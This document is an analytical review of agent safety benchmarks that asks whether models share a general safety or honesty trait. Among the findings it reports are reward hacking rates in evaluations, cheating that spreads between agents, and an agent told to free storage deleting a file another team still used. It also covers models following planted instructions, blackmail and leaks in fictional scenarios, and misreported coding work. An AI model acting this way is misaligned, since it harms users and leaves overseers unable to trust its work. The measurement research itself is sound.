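Wang and colleagues ran four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, which nine developers released in 2024 or 2025. They measured capability by averaging standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning but not planning or tool use.

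| Benchmark | What a safe model does | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | tells harmful from harmless records of agents at work | 21 |
| InjecAgent | ignores instructions planted in material it reads | 22 |
| AgentHarm | does not complete harmful tasks | 19 |
| AgentDojo | ignores planted instructions | 5 |

The three benchmarks with broad coverage rank the models differently. R-Judge and InjecAgent correlate at 0.30, R-Judge and AgentHarm at 0.02, and InjecAgent and AgentHarm at −0.33. The median of these three correlations is 0.02, but the paper reports a median of 0.22 between benchmarks, apparently because it includes MMLU and GPQA.

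For the 18 models with all three results, the partial correlations calculated from the published scores, controlling for capability as measured by GPQA, are about 0.29, −0.05 and −0.27. A shared safety trait would make all three correlations positive. Random error in the scores probably does not explain the disagreement, because random halves of each benchmark's questions rank the models almost identically.

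Parallel analysis of the rank correlations among MMLU, GPQA and the three safety scores (R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm) retained no factor. The first component explained 40.8% of the variance, and its eigenvalue of 2.04 fell below the threshold of about 2.18. With ordinary correlations, the first component explained 48.7%, which would pass that threshold. But R-Judge and InjecAgent load on that component in the same direction as the two capability tests, while AgentHarm loads in the opposite direction, so it is not a general safety factor.

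This is weak evidence that no such factor exists. If each safety test loaded 0.6 on a common trait, any two would correlate at 0.36. Wang's team estimates that a sample of 18 models has only about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4.

Small samples can also suggest relations that do not exist. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which the team first took for a trade-off between recognising risks and declining harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

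### Which measures agree after adjustment

Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with three outside measures: success at simulated customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusal of forbidden requests presented in ways meant to defeat a model's safeguards. The first row of the table gives ordinary rank correlations, and the other rows give correlations adjusted for capability.

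| Score | Task success | Avoids blackmail and leaks | Refuses forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge (specificity) | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Of the adjusted correlations, only the 0.72 between AgentHarm and the forbidden requests is statistically significant. Resampling whole developers gives it an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful demands, one in agent tasks and the other in chat, so the correlation is convergent evidence that they measure the same thing. AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests (−0.01 across 17 models), so the agreement probably does not come from models that refuse almost everything.

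Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever values the researchers filled in for the missing scores, but with the least favourable values its interval included zero.

The evidence that some safety measures capture different things is less certain. AgentHarm correlates only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, which suggests that refusing a user's harmful request and behaving well unprompted are separate tendencies. The interval for the difference between the 0.72 and 0.13 correlations excludes zero when the researchers resample individual models (0.07 to 1.10), but includes zero when they resample whole developers.

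Among the 20 models with both scores, the more capable ones completed more tasks but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in the fictional scenarios. Capability's correlations with the two scores differ by about 1.0, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5. Among newer models, capability was almost unrelated to avoiding blackmail and leaks. The team did not repeat the task-success test on those models, so it is unknown whether the contrast holds for them.

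### How the metric decides the result

Whether R-Judge scores track capability depends on the metric. Recall is the share of harmful records that a model labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of harmless records that it labels safe. Balanced accuracy averages the two. F1, the benchmark's official metric, combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
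|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

To score well on balanced accuracy, a model has to tell harmful records from harmless ones, which takes understanding. A model can get perfect specificity by labelling everything safe, or perfect recall by labelling everything unsafe. Specificity and recall therefore each depend partly on how readily a model labels records unsafe.

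F1 has a different weakness, which is that it can reward a model for labelling everything unsafe. About 52.7% of R-Judge's records are harmful, so a model that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Models that behave very differently can also get the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both have an F1 of about 0.70, but o3-mini labelled 97% of the harmless records safe and caught only about 55% of the harmful ones, while Llama labelled almost everything unsafe.

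The choice of metric can reverse the correlation between two safety measures. After adjustment for capability, R-Judge specificity has a correlation of 0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, while R-Judge recall has a correlation of −0.46. Neither correlation is statistically significant with 18 models.

InjecAgent has a similar problem with invalid answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those. Its score over all 300 items would be 12% if invalid answers all counted as failures and 74% if they all counted as safe. More capable models tended to give more valid answers (a correlation of 0.55), so the rule for scoring invalid answers can also affect how strongly safety appears to depend on capability.

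### A second comparison with newer models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet performance targets. It reports a Kendall's W of 0.10 for agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings of the models. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, which is still no sign of agreement.

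However, InjecAgent's scores varied too little to reveal much agreement with the other benchmarks. Ten of the 11 models in the calculation resisted every attack, and the other failed once in 50 attempts. The disagreement among the remaining three benchmarks is more informative. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm and the best on AgentDojo, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm but followed the planted instructions every time on AgentDojo.

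Model rankings agreed closely across four AgentDojo settings, such as banking and travel, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. But the settings share a method, which may partly explain the agreement. A natural check is whether models rank similarly on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, since both test resistance to planted instructions. Neither study could do this properly, because Wang's team had only five models on AgentDojo and the newer models barely differed on InjecAgent.

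### Differences between developers

Cheating rates differ greatly between developers and between models from the same developer. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks, in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

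| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates among the 20 tested. The exact order is uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but sampling error cannot explain a gap between 1% and 50%. Rates among Google's models vary almost as much as rates across the whole table, so knowing the developer is a poor substitute for testing each model. The rates are not adjusted for capability, which could explain some of the difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models.

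A low rate on this test does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. One of them was GPT-5.4, which is older than the models at the top of Gray Swan's table.

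Developers also rank differently depending on the trait measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of planted instructions. In *FIGS*, the sycophancy test described earlier, Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate of eight models, but its successor, Grok 4.7, has one of the highest cheating rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst on both sycophancy and cheating. Gemini's results are compatible with a general trait, but Grok's suggest separate habits, unless xAI's training changed a great deal between versions.

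Wang and colleagues estimated how much the developer matters among models of similar capability. Across 33 models from seven developers, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 57% of the variation in refusing forbidden requests. Three models with nearly equal capability scores differed widely in avoiding blackmail and leaks, with o3-mini at 0.99, Grok 4.3 at 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.19.

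The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks also varied by developer. It was positive among models from Anthropic (0.71) and OpenAI (0.59) and negative among those from Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00). Each correlation is based on only four to eight models, and two unrelated rankings of four models would match perfectly or be exactly reversed about 8% of the time.

If developers that are strict about one safety habit are also strict about another, the two habits can correlate across models even if they are otherwise unrelated. Model size can create the same kind of correlation between unrelated abilities. A correlation that persists among models from the same developer is therefore better evidence of a common trait.

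### One honesty trait or several habits

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have correlated several kinds of honesty test across a large set of models while controlling for general capability. The case for a single honesty trait therefore depends on indirect evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from changes that affect many models at once. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more honest when they reasoned before answering. This held across model sizes and in several model families, so the effect is hard to attribute to one developer's training. But the researchers used one set of moral dilemmas, and reasoning had no consistent effect on MASK.

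*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that two measures of deception rise together in most models as questions get harder. But both measures come from the same test, and the pattern is within each model, so it does not show that a model that is more deceptive than others on one measure is also more deceptive on a different kind of test.

Training experiments give more direct evidence, and the best of it concerns cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks covered different subjects but had a similar structure, so the models may have learned to exploit that structure.

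How far such a habit spreads may also depend on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a learned tendency to cheat carried over to new coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. Cheating could therefore be close to a single trait in one family and a set of separate habits in another.

Comparisons of existing models partly agree on which ones cheat most. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios and found that o3 cheated by far the most, as two other research groups had also found. These matching results are evidence for a narrow trait, but they come from a very small sample.

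Measures of different kinds of honesty agree less well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most pressure to lie on MASK but often misreported its own coding work. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of models for use by the Dutch government, found only a weak positive relation between factuality and honesty. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. These results are discriminant evidence that honesty differs from knowledge, but they do not show whether honesty is a single trait.

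Even measures of deception in the same conversations can differ. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several of them with human ratings of 60 dialogues. The measure that best matched the ratings was how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, rather than how many false statements the speaker made. These two measures would rank a model that tells one very misleading lie and a model that tells many trivial ones in opposite orders.

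A model's behaviour also depends on what it has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. So two tests of the same trait can disagree because they put the model in different situations.

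On balance, the evidence suggests that models have several partly separate tendencies rather than a single honesty trait. Compliance with harmful requests and cheating on tasks each show some consistency across similar tests, but a model's results on different kinds of honesty often differ. Developers' training probably determines much of each tendency, although training a model on one form of bad behaviour can also lead to others.

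Researchers could test this directly by giving the same models at least three kinds of honesty test, such as tests of lying under pressure, sycophancy and honesty about their own work, each in both chat and agent tasks. Suppose every test had a loading of 0.6 on a common trait after adjustment for capability. Any two tests would then have a correlation of 0.36, and detecting it with 80% probability would take about 60 independent models. The analyst should also subtract each developer's average score and check whether the correlations remain. A developer could also train a single model only to report its own work honestly, then check whether it lies less under pressure.
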